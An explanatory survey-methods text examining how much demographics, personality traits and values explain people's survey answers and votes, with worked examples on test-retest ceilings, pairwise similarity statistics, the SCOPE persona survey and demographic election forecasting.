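A recent survey gives a more exact estimate of the ceiling, though for a different kind of question. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) recruited an online sample of Americans matched to the population on age, sex and ethnicity. A total of 2,058 people completed four rounds of questions in early 2025. The last round repeated 88 questions from the first three, most of them from well-known experiments on judgement and decision-making or from a study of what people would buy at different prices.

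Toubia and colleagues scored each pair of answers by how close together they were on the scale. On average, people reproduced their own answers with an accuracy of about 82 per cent. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) calculated in *Item-Mean Surrogates* that always guessing the average of everybody else's answers, knowing nothing about the person, would score about 76 per cent. Most of the 82 per cent therefore reflects which answers are common rather than who gave them.

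Ahn and colleagues divided the answers into parts to measure differences between people. They used 49 of the repeated questions, all with ordered answers, and converted every scale to 0–100. The median gap between the two interviews was about four weeks.

An invented example with three people and three questions shows how the division works. Each cell gives a person's answers at the first and second interviews, in that order.

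| | Trust in the courts | A higher petrol tax | Sunday shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 96, 66 | 26, 26 | 51, 81 |
| Omar | 25, 55 | 60, 30 | 70, 70 |
| Dan | 59, 59 | 34, 64 | 44, 14 |
| Item mean | 60 | 40 | 55 |

The item mean is the average of all respondents' answers to one question. Subtracting it from a person's answer gives that person's deviation. Ruth's first answer about the courts is 36 points above the item mean and her second is 6 points above. Subtracting the item means also removes differences between the questions themselves, such as the petrol tax being less popular than the courts.

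**Separating stable signal from noise.** Ruth's two deviations on the courts average +21, which is her stable signal, and each interview differs from it by 15 points of noise. The noise cancels exactly only because these numbers are invented. An average of two real interviews would still contain some noise, so Ahn and colleagues didn't try to calculate each person's stable signal. They used a statistical model to estimate the stable share of the variance across the whole sample.

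**From stable signal to general tendency and question-specific signal.** Ruth's stable deviations are +21, −14 and +11, which average +6. She tends to answer slightly higher than other people, whatever the question. The remainder is specific to each question:

| | General tendency | Courts | Petrol tax | Sunday shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | +6 | +15 | −20 | +5 |
| Omar | 0 | −20 | +5 | +15 |
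| Dan | −6 | +5 | +15 | −20 |

Ruth's average answer about the courts is therefore 81, the sum of 60 for the question, 6 for her general tendency and 15 for her tendency on the courts in particular. Knowing all three people's general tendencies would be almost no help in guessing who supports the petrol tax, because Dan, who has the lowest, supports it most.

The invented numbers have roughly the same proportions as the real ones. Ahn and colleagues found that 61.2 per cent of the variance around item means was stable and 38.8 per cent was noise. General tendencies accounted for 6.4 points of the stable part and question-specific signal for 54.8, about 8.5 times as much. Only 1.3 points of the noise came from people answering everything a bit higher on one occasion than on the other.

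"Stable" here means only that a person gives the same answer again, whether or not they hold the view deeply. They may have misread the question the same way twice, or remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. A real change of mind within the four weeks counts as noise.

### What a general description can miss

Most of what is stable in people's answers is specific to the question, while age, sex, income and broad personality traits describe a person in general. These characteristics can therefore miss most of the stable part of an answer even if researchers measure them perfectly. They can still explain more than 6.4 per cent when they are related to the question. For example, if older people are less keen on Sunday shopping, age would predict some of what is stable and specific to a question about it.

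The split also understates how useful general descriptions of a person are, because it counts only a tendency to answer high or low as general. A consistent left-winger might give a high answer on a wealth tax and a low one on longer prison sentences. These deviations cancel out in the person's average, so the method counts them as question-specific, even though the person's politics would predict both.

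*Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability* (Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, 2018) avoids this problem by estimating each person's position on a single political dimension, which could raise their answers to some questions and lower their answers to others, instead of a tendency to answer high. It uses 13 policy questions that Americans answered in January and again in late February 2014, with 513 people in both rounds. The political dimension accounted for 14 per cent of the variation in opinion, stable views that it did not predict for 42 per cent, and instability for 45 per cent. Adding a second political dimension raised the share explained by ideology to 24 per cent and left instability unchanged.

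So even a general measure designed to fit political answers misses more than half of the stable variation in them. For example, people's views on immigration and marijuana were fairly stable, but their other opinions barely helped predict those views.

Lauderdale and colleagues also found evidence on the question that divided Converse and Achen. Instability was 38 per cent among people who knew a lot about politics and 51 per cent among those who knew less. This is a clearer link between instability and the respondent than Achen found, but even well-informed people were often inconsistent.

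### Demographics against the ceiling

In the General Social Survey, eleven groupings, including party, explained 11 to 15 per cent of the variance. No predictor could explain more than 61 per cent, so the groupings explained roughly a fifth to a quarter of what was possible. Without party, and after allowing for chance, the share falls to about a sixth.

These fractions are only a rough guide, because the two surveys differ in their questions and respondents. The General Social Survey asks a national sample about values and attitudes. The 49 repeated questions include ten on support for policies and ten in which people guess how many others support them, and the rest come mostly from experiments on judgement. The people who answered them had stayed for four rounds of an online study, so they may have been more careful than most respondents. The ceiling for ordinary opinion questions could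 well be lower. The 2014 policy questions suggest about 55 per cent, and Zaller and Feldman's figure implies 50 or less. Even if the ceiling were 40 per cent, the eleven groupings would miss more than 60 per cent of the stable variation.

Ahn and colleagues also fitted a regression to the same people's answers to each of the 49 questions, using everything the earlier rounds had recorded about demographics (including party and ideology), personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences. When tested on people whose answers had not been used to fit them, the regressions explained 15.35 per cent of the variance around item means, a quarter of the ceiling. Demographics alone would presumably explain less, while allowing for combinations of characteristics might raise the figure.

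A person's earlier answer to the same question recovers 58 per cent of the question-specific signal, compared with about 10 per cent for a language model given that person's records. The earlier answer does not recover all of the signal because it contains noise from the day the person gave it.

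## Pairs of respondents: do demographically similar people answer alike?

The estimates so far come from predicting one answer at a time. Some researchers instead compare pairs of respondents and ask whether those with similar backgrounds give similar answers. This method produced the often quoted figure that demographics explain only about 1.5 per cent of the variance. The 11 to 15 per cent in the General Social Survey measures something different, so the two figures need not conflict.

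### The SCOPE survey

The 1.5 per cent comes from *The Need for a Socially-Grounded Persona Framework for User Simulation* (Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026). Researchers at the software company Salesforce designed a two-hour, 141-item survey, SCOPE, to collect material for better language-model personas. Thirteen items are demographic. The others cover online and civic behaviour, values, the Big Five traits, daily habits, life history, work and creativity. Of the 141 items, 33 ask for free text.

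Venkit and colleagues recruited people in the United States through social media, professional chat groups and a commercial research platform, and paid them 50 dollars each. They kept 124 of 146 participants after checking for answers written by AI. A third of those kept were white, well below the white share of the American population, because the researchers wanted a racially diverse sample.

The thirteen demographic variables are race, political orientation, country of residence, occupation, relationship status, satisfaction with income, religion, nationality, income, gender, disability or health conditions, age and education. Because these include political orientation, the fair comparison is with the General Social Survey figures that include party.

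### How to compare two people

Venkit and colleagues standardised every variable by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. They then used cosine similarity to measure how alike each pair of participants was. This measure multiplies the two people's scores on each variable, adds up the products, and divides the total by the length of each person's list of scores (the square root of the sum of its squares). The result is 1 for two people with the same profile, around 0 for unrelated profiles and −1 for opposite ones.

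Suppose Ana is one standard deviation above average in age, one below in income and one above in education. Ben matches her on age and income but is one below average in education. Multiplying their scores on each variable gives 1, 1 and −1, which add up to 1. Each person's list of scores has a length of √3, so their similarity is 1/(√3 × √3) = 1/3.

The researchers did this twice for every pair, once with the 13 demographic variables and once with the answers to 134 other questions. A sample of 124 people contains 7,626 pairs. Across those pairs, the correlation between demographic similarity and answer similarity was 0.132. Venkit and colleagues squared it and reported that demographic similarity explains about 1.5 per cent of the variance in response similarity. The square of 0.132 is actually 0.0174, or 1.7 per cent. (Some percentages in their appendix imply a correlation of about 0.11,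 so they may have run the calculation more than once.)

They correctly describe the figure in their abstract as a share of the variance in *similarity*, but in their introduction they call it a share of "behavioral variance among humans", which is a different quantity.

### Squaring twice

If a demographic variable splits respondents into two groups of equal size, and 65 per cent of group A and 35 per cent of group B answer yes to a question, the variable explains 9 per cent of the variance in answers.

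Two people from the same group give the same answer 54.5 per cent of the time (0.65² + 0.35²), and two people from different groups do so 45.5 per cent of the time (2 × 0.65 × 0.35). The correlation across pairs between being in the same group and giving the same answer is the difference, 0.09. This already equals the R² of the group label, so squaring it, which gives 0.8 per cent, understates what the label explains by a factor of eleven.

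Statisticians know this property. Josse and Holmes (2013), in *Tests of independence and Beyond*, review a closely related statistic, the RV coefficient, which also measures whether people who are close together on one set of variables are close together on another. When each set contains a single variable, the RV coefficient equals the squared correlation between the two variables.

Ecologists have run into a similar problem when they compare the species living at different sites. In the simulations in *Analyzing beta diversity*, an analysis of distances between sites always underestimated how much of the variation in species the original data could explain. A University of Washington textbook chapter, *Mantel test*, repeats the advice to use the test only for hypotheses about distances, not about the original variables.

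### From pairs back to answers

With several variables on each side, the pair correlation depends on how many there are and how they overlap, so it no longer equals R². But it's possible to roughly estimate the average R² that would produce a pair correlation of 0.132. The calculation below is this reference's own, not Venkit and colleagues'.

Let p be the number of demographic variables, K the number of questions, and R² the share of variance in a question that the demographic variables jointly explain, averaged over the questions. Assume for now that the demographic variables are uncorrelated and that everyone's vector of scores has about the same length, so dividing by the lengths in the cosine formula makes no difference.

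Suppose we take one demographic variable, such as age, and multiply each person's standardised age by their standardised answer to one question. The average of this product over everybody is r, the correlation between age and the answer. A pair contains two people, so if we multiply all four of their scores together, the average over pairs is r × r, or r², which is the first squaring.

Demographic similarity is a sum over p variables and answer similarity is a sum over K questions, so their covariance is the sum of r² over every combination of variable and question. If the variables are uncorrelated, the r² values for each question add up to that question's R², and the total is K times the average R².

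To turn a covariance into a correlation, divide by the two standard deviations. The same rule supplies them, because a variance is the covariance of something with itself. For demographic similarity, each variable has a squared correlation of 1 with itself and 0 with the others, so the variance is p. For answer similarity, the K questions each contribute 1, and the K(K − 1) combinations of different questions contribute their squared correlations, which average q. That variance is K + K(K − 1)q, or K(1 + (K − 1)q). Dividing gives

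pair correlation = K × R² ÷ √(p × K(1 + (K − 1)q))

which simplifies to

pair correlation = R² × √(K ÷ (p(1 + (K − 1)q)))

The only missing number is q, the average squared correlation between two questions, which can be estimated from a 2026 paper by Suchecki and Florès. *Answering the persona, not the person* analysed 15 attitude questions from the European Social Survey, which 12,442 people had answered in full, and calculated a "participation ratio" of 9.67. This is roughly the number of independent questions that the 15 are equivalent to. It equals K ÷ (1 + (K − 1)q), with K = 15, so q is about 0.04, which corresponds to a typical correlation of 0.2 between two questions.

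The SCOPE questions may overlap more or less than those 15, so the table shows several values of q, with K = 134 and p = 13.

| Average squared correlation between questions (q) | Average R² implied by a pair correlation of 0.132 |
|---|---|
| 0 (no overlap) | 4.1% |
| 0.02 | 7.9% |
| 0.04 | 10.3% |
| 0.05 | 11.4% |
| 0.10 | 15.5% |

For q between 0.02 and 0.05, demographics explain about 8 to 11 per cent of the variance in an average answer. The General Social Survey range of 11 to 15 per cent includes a few points due to chance. The SCOPE estimate should not include these, since it compares each person only with other people. So the two surveys roughly agree, although many SCOPE items cover personality, values and habits rather than political or moral opinions.

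### Weak points in the estimate

Income, occupation and education are correlated, so the assumption that demographic variables are uncorrelated is false. Adding up the r² values therefore counts shared information twice, which makes the implied R² too high. But these correlations also widen the spread of demographic similarity, which lowers the pair correlation and makes the implied R² too low.

Venkit and colleagues' results for single variables allow a rough check of the overall pair correlation. If the 13 demographic variables were uncorrelated, it would equal the sum of the 13 single-variable correlations divided by √13, or 0.154. The actual figure of 0.132 is a little lower, as we would expect if the variables were slightly correlated (an average squared correlation of about 0.03).

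A larger uncertainty is that the researchers do not explain how they turned categories such as race and occupation into numbers. If each race had its own column, p would be larger than 13 and the implied R² would probably be higher. The number of questions, K, is also unclear, because removing the 13 demographic items from the 141 leaves 128, not 134, and free-text answers have no obvious score. But K has little effect on the implied R² once it is large. With 95 questions, about the number left without demographics and free text, the implied R² at q = 0.04 is 10.7 per cent instead of 10.3.

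Cosine similarity also gives every variable the same weight, so irrelevant variables dilute the useful ones. A regression can give irrelevant variables a weight near zero. When Venkit and colleagues tested each variable separately, race had the strongest correlation with answer similarity (0.110), followed by political orientation (0.090), country of residence (0.082), occupation (0.072), religion (0.028), gender (0.023), age (0.003) and education (0.002).

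Under the same assumptions, a similarity score built from only the top four would correlate with answer similarity at about 0.18, a higher correlation than with all thirteen.

Parts of this ranking are surprising. Education is the weakest grouping here, though it was the strongest in the General Social Survey. Age also comes out near zero, even though the survey asks how often people use AI tools. Race may lead partly because of the sample's racial mix, since a grouping accounts for more variation when its groups are closer in size. Country of residence is third, although Venkit and colleagues recruited people based in the United States. When nearly everyone has the same value on a variable, standardising it gives the few exceptions very large scores, so one or two people could have produced the correlation for country.

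### Why 7,626 pairs are worth much less than they seem

Each SCOPE participant appears in 123 pairs, so one person with unusual answers affects 123 of the 7,626 data points. The usual formulas for statistical significance assume independent observations, so they make the result look much more certain than it is.

Williams and Garrido (2026), in *Dyadic Person Similarity Predicts Similarity in Face Judgements*, handled this problem properly in a study of 307 people in the United Kingdom. To test whether a pair correlation could be due to chance, they shuffled which participant had which personality profile and recalculated the correlation, repeating this 1,000 times. To measure its uncertainty, they drew 307 participants at random with replacement and recalculated the correlation, also 1,000 times. For a correlation of 0.194, the 95 per cent interval ran from 0.139 to 0.262. This was roughly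 seven times as wide as the interval of about 0.185 to 0.203 that they would have found if their 46,971 pairs had been independent.

Uncertainty usually shrinks with the square root of the number of people. If SCOPE's data are like these, its interval would run from about 0.04 to 0.23, and the implied R² at q = 0.04 would be between 3 and 18 per cent. Williams and Garrido found that their correlations stabilised at around 120 participants, which is some reassurance about a sample of 124.

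It is no reassurance about smaller groups. Venkit and colleagues also calculated the correlation separately within each racial group:

| Group | People | Pairs | Pair correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 41 | 820 | 0.155 |
| African American | 24 | 276 | 0.208 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 25 | 300 | 0.076 |
| Asian | 18 | 153 | −0.004 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 9 | 36 | −0.005 |

These numbers can't support their conclusion that the degree to which demographics explain answers varies considerably between races. By the same scaling, the margin of error is about 0.2 in either direction for 24 people and wider still for nine, so all five groups could have the same underlying correlation.

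### Personality and background in judgements of faces

The British study also compares traits with demographics. Participants rated 24 photographs of faces for trustworthiness, dominance, attractiveness, sociability, aggressiveness and intelligence, then completed a 60-item Big Five questionnaire. Williams and Garrido standardised each person's ratings to remove any general tendency to rate faces high or low, leaving relative judgements, such as which faces a person trusted more than others.

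Pairs with similar personalities rated faces more similarly. Similarity in traits, measured with 60 questions, explained 4.0 per cent of the variance in rating similarity. Adding similarity in age, gender, ethnicity and region raised the figure to 7.8 per cent, so demographics added nearly as much as traits explained alone. Ethnicity accounted for most of the increase, with a regression weight of 0.170, compared with 0.190 for traits. Similarity in self-rated social traits, such as confidence and meanness, explained less, at 1.8 per cent alone and 6.1 per cent with demographics.

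Like SCOPE's 1.5 per cent, these percentages are shares of variance in similarity, and they probably understate how well personality and background predict the ratings themselves. The formula used for SCOPE cannot convert them into shares of variance in the ratings, because it assumes uncorrelated predictors and the 60 personality items are designed to correlate in groups of twelve.

Williams and Garrido also estimated a ceiling on how much of the similarity between pairs could be explained. They split each person's ratings in half at random and found that pair similarity in one half correlated with pair similarity in the other at 0.558 on average. Dividing 0.194 by 0.558, they say that personality explains about 35 per cent of what could be explained. But this is a ratio of correlations, while their 4.0 per cent figure is on the scale of squared correlations. On that scale, the ratio is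 12 per cent.

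## Predicting votes and party from demographics

Votes are the survey answers that people most often expect demographics to decide. After every American election, newspapers report how groups such as Latinos, Catholics and white men without degrees voted, and campaigns plan around the same groups. Votes are also simpler to study than most attitudes, because nearly every American voter chooses one of two candidates, so a prediction is either right or wrong.

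### The Columbia studies

The idea of predicting votes from demographics goes back to researchers at Columbia University. For *The People's Choice* (1944), Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet interviewed voters in Erie County, Ohio, during the 1940 presidential campaign. They combined social and economic status, religion, and town or country residence into an index of how a person was likely to vote. In *Voting* (1954), Berelson, Lazarsfeld and William McPhee compared voting to cultural tastes, which come from "ethnic, sectional, class, and family traditions". In their view, people mostly talk to others like themselves, and these conversations reinforce their existing leanings.

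Many political scientists think that American social groups have lined up more closely with the parties since the 1950s, a process they call social sorting. If so, a voter's background should predict their vote better now than it did then.

### American elections from 1952 to 2020

Kim and Zilinsky tested how well demographics predict votes, using the American National Election Studies, which survey a national sample. They included only people who said they had voted for the Democrat or the Republican. They fitted a separate model for each election and tested it on the fifth of respondents left out of the fitting.

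The predictions came from two methods, logistic regression and a random forest. Logistic regression gives each characteristic a weight, adds up the weights and turns the total into a probability. A random forest builds many decision trees, each from a random part of the data, and combines their results. Each tree splits voters repeatedly, for example by age and then by education. The forest can pick up combinations that a simple regression misses, such as education mattering more among white voters than among black voters.

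The table shows the average percentage of correct guesses. "Party" means whether a person identifies as a Democrat or a Republican, leaving out independents.

| Predictors | Vote, random forest | Vote, logistic regression | Party, random forest | Party, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, race, education, income | 63.9% | 64.5% | 63.4% | 63.9% |
| The same five plus religion, church attendance, region, type of area, work, home ownership and marital status | 67.4% | 66.8% | 67.2% | 67.0% |

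The random forests did no better than the regressions with five variables and barely better with the longer list, so combinations of characteristics seem to add little to the predictions. Predicting party is harder when independents are included. The models predicted party correctly 56 per cent of the time with three categories, and about 25 per cent of the time on the usual seven-point scale from strong Democrat to strong Republican.

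Always guessing the more popular candidate would be right for about 54 per cent of voters, that candidate's average share of the two-party vote in the official returns for these 18 elections. Five demographic variables raise this accuracy by about ten points, and the longer list by about 13. The predictions are still wrong for roughly a third of voters.

Kim and Zilinsky found no statistically significant trend in accuracy over the 68 years with any method, outcome or list of variables they used. They conclude that demographic sorting is neither large nor growing.

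That conclusion is a little too strong, because accuracy can miss a real change. Suppose two groups of equal size both vote 70 per cent Republican. If one moves to 85 per cent and the other to 55, the best guess for everyone is still Republican and is still right 70 per cent of the time, although the groups are now 30 points apart. Kim and Zilinsky also calculated the AUC, which doesn't have this weakness. It is the chance that a model gives a random Republican voter a higher probability of voting Republican than it gives a random Democratic voter, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC rose significantly for both vote and party, with a slope of 0.0019. If that is the rise per year, as seems likely, the total rise between 1952 and 2020 was about 0.13. Demographics may therefore separate the two sides better than they used to, although they don't produce more correct guesses.

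### Party identity

Adding party identity to the five variables makes a much larger difference. Accuracy never exceeded 85 per cent before the 1992 election, but it has generally been at least 90 per cent since 1996. *The American Voter* (1960), the classic account of why party matters, compared some voters to a car buyer who knows nothing about cars except which make they prefer.

Demographic variables predict party identity correctly for only 63.4 per cent of people. Most of the information that makes party identity so useful for predicting votes is therefore missing from the demographic variables.

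Adding people's positions on policy issues to models that already included demographics and party raised accuracy by only 0.5 points on average. Adding everything else in the survey raised it by 7.9 points, though by much less in recent elections. Some of those extra questions come close to asking about the vote itself, such as whether the respondent thought the Democratic candidate was honest, which was a useful predictor in 2016. Personal values and personality traits might also improve on demographics, but finding out requires testing them on the same respondents.

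### Why large group differences leave many wrong guesses

In 2020, a white man with only a high school diploma was much more likely to vote Republican than a woman of colour with a degree. Even so, Kim and Zilinsky's best demographic model predicted the wrong vote for 34 per cent of voters that year.

Education shows how a large gap between groups can still be a weak predictor of individual votes. Calvo, Pons and Shapiro (2025), in *Pitfalls of Demographic Forecasts of US Elections*, estimated from the same surveys that turning every high school graduate into a college graduate would have cut the Republican share of the 2020 vote by 22 points. Suppose two groups of equal size differ by that much, with 59 per cent of high school graduates and 37 per cent of college graduates voting Republican. Always guessing Democrat would be right 52 per cent of the time, while guessing Republican for high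 school graduates and Democrat for college graduates would be right 61 per cent of the time. A 22-point gap is huge by the standards of political commentary, but in this example education explains only about 5 per cent of the variance in votes, and guesses based on it are wrong for nearly four voters in ten.

The gaps between demographic groups also can't just be added together, because the same person may have one characteristic that points towards the Republicans and another that points towards the Democrats. Trends can cancel out too. Kim and Zilinsky note that education increasingly divided voters between 2012 and 2020, while race seems to have divided them less.

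Black Americans are the main exception. Race alone predicts their vote well, since about nine in ten have voted Democratic in most recent presidential elections. But they are a small part of the electorate. Suppose that they are 12 per cent of voters, that 90 per cent of them vote Democratic, and that everyone else splits 53 to 47 in favour of the Republican. The Democrat then wins 52 per cent overall, so guessing the Democrat for every voter is right 52 per cent of the time. Guessing the Democrat for black voters and the Republican for everyone else is right 57 per cent of the time. Race therefore adds five points, a good part of everything demographics contribute. Even if every black voter chose the Democrat, the second method would be right only 59 per cent of the time, because it would still be right for only 53 per cent of the other voters.

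### Guessing the group from the answers

The opposite test gives much stronger results. Bertrand and Kamenica (2020, *Coming apart?*) trained algorithms to guess which of two groups an American belonged to from their attitudes, time use, purchases, or choice of magazines, films and television. They built each model on 70 per cent of the people and tested it on the rest. The attitudes came from 83 questions in the General Social Survey. The table shows how often the algorithm guessed correctly from attitudes alone, where chance would give 50 per cent.

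| Groups | 1976 | 1996 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top and bottom quarter by household income | 74.8% | 75.5% | 76.8% |
| High school or less, and more than high school | 71.1% | 72.6% | 72.0% |
| Men and women | 73.1% | 70.2% | 69.2% |
| White and non-white | 80.1% | 75.9% | 75.4% |
| Liberal and conservative | 68.5% | 74.2% | 81.0% |

Purchases and possessions worked even better, predicting a person's income group correctly 85 to 89 per cent of the time. In 2016, whether someone owned an iPhone was enough to predict it correctly 69.8 per cent of the time. Some of this reflects money rather than taste, as Bertrand and Kamenica point out about dishwashers. Purchases also predicted a person's sex almost perfectly, mainly because of make-up and personal care products.

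Attitudes predict a person's sex correctly 69 per cent of the time, although sex accounts for only 0.6 per cent of the variation in an average answer. For one yes/no answer and one pair of groups, the squared correlation is the same whichever of the two a researcher tries to predict. Attitudes together predict sex better than a single answer does because small differences add up across 83 questions. In 2009, the best single television programme for telling liberals from conservatives, *The O'Reilly Factor*, identified them correctly 57 per cent of the time, while all the programmes together did so 71 per cent of the time. Someone predicting a vote from demographics has only a handful of variables to combine.

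The design also makes the guesses easier. Bertrand and Kamenica compared the richest quarter of the population with the poorest and left out the middle half, who are the hardest to place. They also made the two groups equal in size. Suppose 75 per cent of one group and 25 per cent of another give a certain pattern of answers. If the groups are the same size, three in four people with that pattern belong to the first group. If the first group is only a tenth of the population, three in four belong to the second. So 75 per cent accuracy in the balanced test doesn't mean that a researcher could pick out the members of a minority from their survey answers.

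Over the four decades, attitudes became a much better guide to ideology and a slightly better guide to income, but no better a guide to sex, race or education. *Have the US Partisans Become More Predictable?*, presented at a conference in August 2026, used about 185 variables per year from the General Social Survey, including attitudes, lifestyle and tastes as well as demographics. The AUC for telling Democrats from Republicans rose from 0.692 in 1988 to 0.915 in 2024. The main reason is probably that the two parties' supporters now differ more in their opinions, since accuracy from demographics alone has stayed flat.

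### Why demographic forecasts fail

Demographics might predict elections even if they predict individual votes poorly, because errors about individuals can cancel out in a total. Some well-known books have relied on this. In *The Emerging Republican Majority* (1969), Kevin Phillips argued that the growth of the suburbs and the South would help the Republicans. In *The Emerging Democratic Majority* (2002), John Judis and Ruy Teixeira expected the growth of Latino and other groups to help the Democrats.

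The method is to multiply each group's expected share of the electorate by its current support for a party and add up the results:

Forecast = (share of group 1 × support in group 1) + (share of group 2 × support in group 2) + …

Suppose that group A makes up 30 per cent of voters and votes 35 per cent Republican, while group B makes up 70 per cent and votes 55 per cent Republican. The Republican share is 49 per cent. If group A grows to 32 per cent by the next election, a forecast based only on that change is 48.6 per cent. But if both groups also move three points towards the Republicans, the Republicans win with 51.6 per cent.

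Calvo and colleagues tested how well demographics could forecast votes in presidential elections from 1952 to 2020. They fitted a logistic regression to data from one election, using age, gender, race, education, income and local population density, and applied it to the people who voted in later elections. This gave the forecasts an unrealistic advantage because it assumed perfect knowledge of the future electorate, including who would turn out.

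The forecasts still did badly. For the next election, they were about as accurate as assuming the last result would repeat, and their typical error was 22.1 per cent larger than that of always predicting a 50–50 split. Calvo and colleagues found no improvement when they forecast up to five elections ahead or added religion, occupation, region and other variables.

The 50–50 rule looks good partly in hindsight, because most of these presidential elections turned out to be close. In elections to Congress, which the Democrats dominated for decades, assuming that the last result would repeat was the better rule. But the demographic forecasts generally failed to beat that rule too.

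The same models fitted individual votes modestly well within a single election. Their typical error was 6.9 per cent smaller than if every voter had been given the same probability, which is equivalent to explaining about 13 per cent of the variance. Demographics therefore predict votes only slightly better than they predict the average answer in the General Social Survey. Random forests with the longer list of variables had an error 18 per cent smaller than the same baseline, equivalent to explaining about a third of the variance. This is hard to reconcile with Kim and Zilinsky's 67.4 per cent accuracy from a similar list, since a model that explains a third of the variance would usually predict about three-quarters of votes correctly. The better fit did not improve the forecasts.

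One reason for the failure is that the electorate's demographics change slowly. From one election to the next, demographic change shifted the forecast by only about an eighth as much as results typically changed.

Models fitted to counties instead of individuals forecast much larger changes. Calvo and colleagues' county model explained about 55 per cent of the variance in county results, and it implied that turning every high school graduate into a college graduate would have cut the 2020 Republican share by 73 points, compared with 22 in the individual model. Some of the extra fit comes from averaging, since individual quirks cancel out in a county of thousands. But people also sort themselves into places, so counties with many graduates differ from others in many ways besides education, and a county model counts all those differences as effects of education. Assuming that a pattern among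 places also holds for individuals is called the ecological fallacy. The large changes that the county model forecast did not happen, and its errors five elections ahead were more than three times as large as if it had simply assumed that the next result would match the last. David Darmofal's research, discussed in the Niskanen Center's *Is Demographic and Geographic Polarization Overstated?*, also found that demographics predict the voting of places somewhat better than that of individuals.

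The way demographic groups vote also changes over time. Calvo and colleagues used models from two different elections to estimate how likely the same people were to vote Republican, then correlated the two sets of estimates. The correlation was 0.82 for neighbouring elections and 0.72 for those five elections apart. With the longer list of variables, the correlations were lower, at 0.77 and 0.67, so the extra detail that helps fit one election goes out of date fastest. The links between demographics and people's positions on policy issues were, if anything, less stable. Averaging several past elections improved the forecasts slightly at best, and projecting recent trends forward made them worse.

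Parties respond to demographic forecasts. After losing in 2012, the Republicans published a report warning that demographic change favoured the Democrats and urging the party to win over Latino and other minority voters. Calvo and colleagues compared party platforms on 11 issues with the direction demographic change should have pushed voters. The parties tended to move in the predicted direction (a rank correlation of 0.50, with a wide margin of error), but voters' stated positions did not. The parties may have reacted to changes in opinion that never happened, or the surveys may have missed real changes, since some questions ask whether people want the government to do more or less than it already does.

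Forecasters have had more trouble with recent elections. Latino voters, one of the groups in Judis and Teixeira's Democratic majority, moved towards Donald Trump in 2024. A year later, every major demographic group swung towards the Democrats in the elections for governor in Virginia and New Jersey, according to Morris (2026). A swing that all groups share can change who wins, but a forecast based only on group sizes cannot predict it.

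## Demographics, traits and values tested on the same respondents

Kim and Zilinsky's five demographic variables predicted about 64 per cent of American votes correctly. Traits and values might do better, but an R² for age and income from one survey can't be compared with an R² for values from another, because the questions, samples and scoring all differ. To compare them fairly, researchers need to measure every kind of predictor on the same people and use each to predict the same outcome.

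### Entering predictors in turn

Most researchers who make this comparison use hierarchical regression. They group the predictors into blocks, such as demographics, traits and values, and add one block at a time. After each step they measure the increase in R² and test whether it is larger than unrelated predictors would produce by chance.

The order in which blocks of predictors enter a regression matters whenever the blocks overlap. Suppose age explains 5 per cent of the variance in answers to a question about policing on its own, the importance people give to security explains 15 per cent on its own, and the two together explain 17 per cent. If age enters first, it accounts for 5 points and security adds 12. If security enters first, it accounts for 15 points and age adds 2. Either predictor could account for the 3 points that shift (5 + 15 − 17), because older people tend to value security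 more, so those points count towards whichever enters first.

A block that enters last therefore adds only what the other blocks leave unexplained. Desmet and Wacziarg's partial R² measures this, since dropping one grouping from a full regression is the same as entering it last. Researchers usually enter demographics first, reasoning that a person's age and sex come before their opinions. This order favors demographics as much as possible, so it is unlikely to be the reason when they still explain little.

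### Values and traits as predictors of a vote

Caprara, Schwartz and colleagues (2006), in *Personality and Politics*, compared how well demographics, traits and values predicted votes in Italy's 2001 election, which was mainly a contest between a centre-left and a centre-right coalition. Psychology students in Rome each gave questionnaires to six people, spread across age groups and both sexes, so the respondents were not a random sample of Italians. Of the 4,376 people who took part, 3,044 had voted for one of the two coalitions and said which. Among these voters, 56.4 per cent had chosen the centre-left, so a prediction has to be right more often than that to improve on guessing centre-left for everyone.

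The demographic block contained age, gender, income and education. The researchers measured the Big Five traits with a 60-item questionnaire and split each trait into two narrower "facets". Agreeableness, for example, became cooperativeness and politeness. This gave them ten trait scores to compare with Schwartz's ten values, which they measured with 40 portraits. They then ran the regression in both orders.

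| Order of entry | Demographics only | After the second block | After the third block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics, traits, values | 0.022 (57.8% correct) | 0.087 (61.9%) | 0.216 (67.2%) |
| Demographics, values, traits | 0.022 (57.8% correct) | 0.207 (66.5%) | 0.216 (67.2%) |

The figures outside the brackets are a "pseudo-R²". Logistic regression predicts a probability, so the calculation uses the likelihood, which is how probable the model makes the votes people actually cast, instead of squared errors. It compares this with the likelihood when everyone has the same chance of voting centre-left. The result can't reach 1 for a yes/no outcome, so Nagelkerke's version, which Caprara and colleagues used, divides it by its highest possible value, about 0.75 when votes split 56 to 44. Undoing the division turns 0.216 into about 0.16, which is better to compare with an ordinary R². Demographics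 alone come to about 0.02 on either scale.

Age, gender, income and education together improved the accuracy of predicted survey answers by 1.4 percentage points. Adding personality traits improved it by another 4.1 points, and then adding values improved it by a further 5.3. When values were added before traits, traits improved accuracy by only 0.7 points and pseudo-R² by 0.009.

Comparing the two orders divides the 0.194 that traits and values added to demographics into three parts. Only values could account for 0.129 of it, only traits for 0.009, and either one for the other 0.056. Traits did predict the vote beyond demographics, but values could also account for most of what traits added.

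Caprara and colleagues conclude that values "fully trumped traits". This fairly describes the size of the effects, although the test was strict. The final gain from traits had a p-value of 0.022, which would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold, but the researchers set theirs at 0.1 per cent because their sample was large. Ten predictors unrelated to the outcome would have produced about half of that gain by chance.

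Universalism was the strongest predictor among the values. Each extra point a person gave it on a six-point scale multiplied their odds of voting centre-left by 2.4, so a voter otherwise equally likely to choose either side had about a 70 per cent chance of choosing the centre-left. An extra point for security cut the same voter's chance to about 36 per cent. Among the traits, more cooperative and more open people tended to vote centre-left and more dominant people centre-right, but these associations no longer held once values were added to the model.

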